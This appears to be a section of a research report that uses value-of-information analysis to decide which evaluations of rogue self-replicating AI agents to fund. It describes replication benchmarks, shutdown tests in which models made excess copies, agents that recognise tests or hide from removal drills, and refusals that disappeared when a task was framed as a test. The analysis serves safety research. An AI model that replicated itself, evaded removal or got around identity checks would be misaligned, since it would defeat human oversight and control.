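Measuring b and r would be better than guessing a range for them. But nobody can afford to measure every parameter well, and some measurements wouldn't change what a government does. Health economists use value-of-information analysis to decide which studies to pay for, and the same method works for evaluations of AI agents. It estimates what a measurement is worth before anyone makes it. (All worked figures in this section are illustrative.)

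### What it is worth to know a parameter

Imagine two defenders with the same uncertain estimates. One chooses between purging and limits today and takes whichever has the lower expected loss. The other learns the true value of a parameter, θ, before choosing. The value of learning θ is how much lower the second defender's loss is, averaged over the values θ might turn out to have:

value of learning θ = min E[L] − E_θ(min E[L | θ])

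Here L is the loss from a choice, E is an average over whatever is still unknown, and "min" means taking the better of the two choices.

If θ includes all the uncertain parameters, the formula gives the expected value of perfect information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes this as an upper bound on what new research could be worth. A real study is worth less because it only produces an estimate, which may be wrong. *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy*, which compares treatments for a pituitary tumour, calls the value of such a study the expected value of sample information. The formula is the same, with the study's result in place of the true θ.

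Information has value only if it could change the choice. In the guide's example, a government will adopt a health policy if it expects the policy to prevent more than 500 strokes. If the government already knows that the true number is between 600 and 900, learning the exact number has no value for that decision.

### A worked example

Suppose the replication rate b is either 0.05 or 0.25 per day and the removal rate r is either 0.10 or 0.30 per day, with all four combinations equally likely. One new lineage starts each day (c = 1), and the reachable pool K is 1,000 copies. The loss under purging is the long-run number of copies, which is c/(r − b) if r > b and K if r < b. The loss under limits is equivalent to 200 copies in every case.

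| Replication rate b | Removal rate r | Loss under purging | Loss under limits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 20 | 200 | Purging |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 4 | 200 | Purging |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 200 | Limits |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 20 | 200 | Purging |

The mean loss under purging is 1,044/4, or 261, so a defender who has to choose today should choose limits, even though purging is better in three cases out of four.

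Suppose the defender can learn b first. If b is 0.05, the defender switches to purging, which loses 12 on average. The defender stays with limits and loses 200 if b is 0.25, because purging would then lose 510 on average. The expected loss is (12 + 200)/2, or 106, so learning b is worth 200 − 106 = 94. Learning r is also worth 94, because purging loses 12 on average if r is 0.30 and 510 if r is 0.10.

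A defender who knows both b and r can pick the better response in each case. The expected loss falls to (20 + 4 + 200 + 20)/4, or 61, so learning both is worth 139. This is less than twice 94 because the study of r is unnecessary if b turns out to be 0.05. Purging is then the better response whatever r is. A funder could therefore pay for the study of b first and commission the study of r only if b is 0.25, when learning r is worth 90.

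Two studies can also be worth more together than separately. If limiting resources causes a loss of 600 instead of 200, the defender would choose purging before seeing either study. Learning only b or only r wouldn't change that choice, because even after an unfavorable result, the expected loss from purging is 510. Learning both reduces the expected loss by 100, but a funder who judged each study separately would reject both.

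So far we have treated c as known. Suppose instead that it could be either 0.5 or 1.5. Tripling c triples the number of copies in three of the four cases, but it raises the mean loss under purging only from 255.5 to 266.5. Limits are the better choice at both values, so learning c is worth nothing.

If c is equally likely to be 0 or 2, its average is still 1, but there is a 50% chance that no lineage ever starts. The expected loss under purging drops to 136, and purging becomes the first choice. If the defender learns that c is 0, they purge and lose nothing. If they learn that c is 2, they switch to limits and lose 200, because purging would lose them 272. Learning c therefore cuts the expected loss from 136 to 100, so it is worth 36.

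| Possible values of c | Mean loss under purging | First choice | Value of learning c | Value of learning b or r alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 1.5 | 261 | Limits | 0 | 94 |
| 0 or 2 | 136 | Purging | 36 | 30 |

Any ranking of evaluations is only as reliable as the parameter ranges it assumes. The creation rate goes from worthless to the most valuable single parameter to study only because its plausible range is wider. Different ranges can also make a valuable study worthless. If c is 1 and r is either 0.30 or 0.50, purging is the better choice in every case, so a study of b is worth nothing.

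The result also depends on the example's assumption that the pool is a hard ceiling. If replication slowed as the pool filled, the population would level off at 600 instead of 1,000 when b is 0.25 and r is 0.10. Purging would then be the first choice, with a mean loss of 161, and learning b or r would be worth 55.

The value of an evaluation also depends on what counts as a loss. *Quantifying the Value of Perfect Information in Emergency Vaccination Campaigns* considers three aims for controlling a livestock disease: the shortest epidemic, the fewest animals culled and the lowest cost. Severe culling is likely to suit the first aim and mass vaccination the second. A government would likewise have to decide how many rejected honest customers are as bad as one rogue copy before it could put a value on any evaluation.

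### Small, biased and late studies

A small study can provide much of the value of knowing b exactly. Suppose each attempt lasts a day and adds one copy if it succeeds, so that b = 0.05 or 0.25 means a success rate of 5% or 25%. In the example with c = 1, ten test attempts are worth 48 if the defender treats replication as fast after two or more successes. Twenty attempts are worth 73 with a threshold of three successes, and fifty are worth 90 with a threshold of seven. Perfect knowledge of b would add only 4 more. *Value of Information* recommends this kind of calculation for designing research because it shows when more data stop being worth their cost.

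The kind of error a study makes also affects its value, because missing fast replication is worse than raising a false alarm. Choosing purging when b is really 0.25 adds 310 to the average loss, while choosing limits when b is really 0.05 adds 188. A test that misses fast replication 40% of the time but never raises a false alarm is worth 32, compared with 56 for a test that never misses it but raises a false alarm 40% of the time.

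Real tests probably err in the more harmful direction, by underestimating how badly a model could behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

Even an accurate result can come too late. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* studies ways of culling livestock in epidemics like Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak. In one case, knowing from the start how the disease spread was worth £45.9 million, but learning it a month into the epidemic was worth only £0.78 million, or 1.7% as much. If the number of rogue copies doubled every few days, there would be even less time to act on what an evaluation found.

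A quick, rough test can therefore beat a slow, accurate one. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* weighs a test's accuracy, duration and cost for chemicals. If the losses in the example are yearly, a three-month test of b that is right 80% of the time is worth 44 a year, and a two-year test that is always right is worth 94. If new AI models make both results useless three years from now, the quick test is worth more in total (122 against 94). If that takes five years, the slow test is worth more (282 against 210). Three years seems generous given how fast success rates have been rising.

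Every government and cloud provider could use the same estimate of b, so its total value could greatly exceed what any one of them would pay. This is a good argument for public funding. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money* similarly multiplies the value of information for one patient by the 1.6 million people whose treatment could change.

### What each evaluation would have to record

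*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that evaluators should start from the decision their results will inform. Six kinds of evaluation would help in choosing between purging rogue agents and limiting their resources in advance.

| Evaluation | Parameters | What it has to record |
|---|---|---|
| Timed replication, including the search for a target | τ, q, κ | Length of every attempt, including failures; search time; working copies added |
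| Removal drill against live copies | r, L | Time to detect, identify and shut down each copy; copies that restart or that nobody finds |
| Test of identity and payment checks | ρ, A, Q | Applications approved; cost and time per account; copies per account; honest customers rejected; what rejected agents do next |
| Test of whether an agent can cover its costs | e, k, s | All income and spending, including any help from people |
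| Population-size test | p(N), κ, μ | Success at each group size; copies added per success; losses |
| Incident audit | c | Number and type of runs searched; how far each incident went; shared causes |

Most published replication tests report success rates, but few report time or cost. None of the tests described in earlier sections measured how long copies survive while people are hunting them.

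**Timed replication.** Palisade timed its agents' successful copies but gave the agents the target's address, so those times don't include the search for a target. Researchers could measure that search without releasing an agent on the internet. They could first survey what share of reachable servers have both a suitable GPU and a known security flaw, then build a closed network with the same share of such servers and see how long an agent takes to find one.

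Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, present what they believe is the first standard benchmark for self-replication. They gave eight models five tasks in containers, which are isolated environments on a computer. The tasks required an agent to copy its own code, start a new process, leave a process running in the background, set a program to restart on a schedule, and copy its code into a neighbouring container. The models succeeded in 26 of the 40 model-task combinations (65%).

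That 65% cannot be used as a value for q. Each container had about one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of a capable model, so the agents copied their code but not the model. In two of the tasks, an agent could pass by launching or scheduling a harmless program instead of a copy of itself. The benchmark rates replication and persistence from 0 to 5, and the best results were level 2 on both, which was the highest level the five tasks tested.

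Unlike most evaluations, SOCK records the time to the first copy, but it combines this time with success, detectability, reasoning and resource use in a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two of the five tasks and tied for first place with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but came last, apparently because it was slow and went over budget on two of them. These scores are not enough to work out b, but Raizada and colleagues also released the records of individual tasks, which should still include the times.

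In a **removal drill**, researchers would start agents with a harmless goal on a closed network and let a security team hunt for them. To measure L as well as r, the researchers would have to keep the start date secret from the team. The nearest published experiments are the termination tests by Shanghai AI Lab and Zhang and colleagues, but the automated process in those tests never has to detect or identify anything. Zhang and colleagues also report the number of excess copies (60 in total for DeepSeek-V3, for example) but not how long each copy lasted.

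Any estimate of the removal rate r from a drill has to include the copies that survive it. Suppose 20 copies start together and the drill lasts ten days. The team removes 15 of them after an average of four days, and five are still running at the end. Averaging the lifetimes of only the removed copies gives four days, or r = 0.25 per day. But the 20 copies ran for a total of 15 × 4 + 5 × 10 = 110 copy-days, so r is about 15/110, or 0.14 per day. If the replication rate b is 0.20 per day, the first estimate implies that the population is shrinking when it is actually growing.

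**Identity and payment checks.** Raizada and colleagues left out buying compute because financial access is complicated to simulate. A cloud provider could avoid the need for simulation by letting researchers' agents apply for real accounts without telling its fraud team which applications are tests. The most useful measurement would be how many rejected agents turn to stealing compute.

A test of whether agents can cover their costs needs real customers and close supervision, because results from a simulated market would mostly reflect its designers' assumptions about prices. It also needs to run for a long time or use many agents. For example, an agent that wins one $20,000 bug bounty a year on average could afford to rent an A100, but a 30-day test of that agent alone would have a 92% chance of recording no income.

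Crawley and Tanaka want AI developers to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments, estimate the critical population size for each new generation of models, and keep deployments below it. Large tests are feasible, since Zhan and colleagues, whom they cite, tested up to 1,024 agents on software reproduction tasks.

These evaluations would not be prohibitively expensive with small models. If each agent needs one A100 at $1–2 an hour, a hundred one-hour trials with 1,024 agents would cost about $102,000 to $205,000. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, increasing the group from 16 to 1,024 agents raises the success rate from 10% to 22%. A hundred trials at each size would probably be enough to detect that difference, but not to locate the critical size precisely.

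**Incident audits.** Developers already hold most of the records needed for an audit. In the worked example, it matters a lot whether lineages ever start, but not whether they start 0.5 or 1.5 times a day. An audit may therefore only need to distinguish "practically never" from "regularly". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) recommends incident reporting but warns that the most severe incidents may go undetected, so an audit that finds no incidents should not be taken as proof that none occurred.

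### How far to trust the results

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of dangerous properties in AI systems released up to mid-2025. They rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", because they found one study for it and one against. (The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the danger.)

Much of this conflict disappears if one asks about individual parameters instead of replication as a whole. In Pan and colleagues' favourable study, agents already had access to the machine they copied themselves to. Black and colleagues' unfavourable one, RepliBench, also tests whether agents can obtain resources and persist. A model could easily be good at copying itself but bad at obtaining a server. A defender needs to know how bad, which an overall verdict on replication doesn't show.

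No study in the review scored highly on external validity, meaning how well its findings carry over to real deployment. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may be unable to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties. They are probably right about a complete test, since nobody should release a replicating agent on the open internet. But researchers can test separate parts realistically. They can survey servers on the real internet, apply for accounts with a real provider, and run a drill with real incident responders on a closed network.

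Agents may also recognise that they are in a test. This probably matters least when researchers tell an agent to replicate and measure how well it does. Palisade found that the Qwen models' refusals could disappear when the prompt presented the task as a test, so recognition may raise the measured success rate. Recognition is a bigger problem for removal drills, because an agent that knows it is in a drill may not bother to hide, and researchers would then overestimate r. They could check for this by running the same drill with and without obvious signs that it is a drill, and comparing how long the copies last.

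Replication tests can start a rogue lineage. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic was testing its models without the public versions' extra safeguards so that researchers could measure the underlying models' capabilities. Replication tests also need to run without those safeguards, which makes a mistake in the test environment more dangerous.

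If each of a programme's 1,000 runs has a one in 100,000 chance of letting a lineage escape, the overall chance of an escape is 1%. With a pool of 1,000 copies, the expected loss is at most 10 copies, far fewer than the 94 that learning b is worth in the worked example. At one in 10,000 per run, the expected loss could reach about 95 copies, and the programme would no longer be worth running. Physically isolating the runs from the internet is therefore worth considerable inconvenience.

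Publication carries a smaller risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods that draw out more dangerous capabilities, rather than only test for them, could be sensitive to share. Palisade published its code, as did Raizada and colleagues, which lets others check and repeat the work but also makes it easier to build a replicating agent. Defenders mainly need the rates, times and costs, which researchers can publish without the software. Removal drills call for more care, because describing which copies survived, and why, would help the next agent hide. Researchers should share those details privately with security teams.

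### Where the first money should go

The cheapest step is to analyse existing data. Palisade published the traces of its experiments, which presumably show how long both failed and successful attempts lasted. An analyst could use them to estimate τ, excluding the search, in a few days.

The first large grant should probably pay for timed replication and a removal drill on the same closed network. The plausible values of the replication rate b and the removal rate r overlap widely. A copy might take from a few hours to several weeks to make another, depending on the search, and known intruders have gone unnoticed for anywhere from days to more than a year. Measuring b and r is most valuable when they overlap like this, and measuring them together also covers the case where knowing one is useless without the other. The joint experiment would show directly whether the copies multiply faster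 than defenders can remove them, at least on that network.

Tests of identity and payment checks should come next. If nearly all copies that fail these checks can steal compute, there is little reason to fund the test of whether agents can cover their costs. Population-size tests become more urgent if single copies are slightly below the growth threshold, because cooperation could push a large group over it. Incident audits are cheap enough to run alongside the other tests.

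AI developers may not pay for many of these evaluations. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version removed it. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released. A company has little reason to fund an evaluation that cannot change its decisions, even when the result would be valuable to everyone else.

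Governments have more reason to pay for these evaluations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess the risk of losing control of a system, and Uuk and colleagues add that replication tests are also useful for studying deliberate misuse. But there is still little public work. UK AISI's *RepliBench*, which introduced a replication benchmark, described empirical evaluations of replication as "relatively scarce" at the time. Removal drills and payment tests need cloud providers, payment firms and security teams to cooperate, which a government can arrange more easily than an AI company can.
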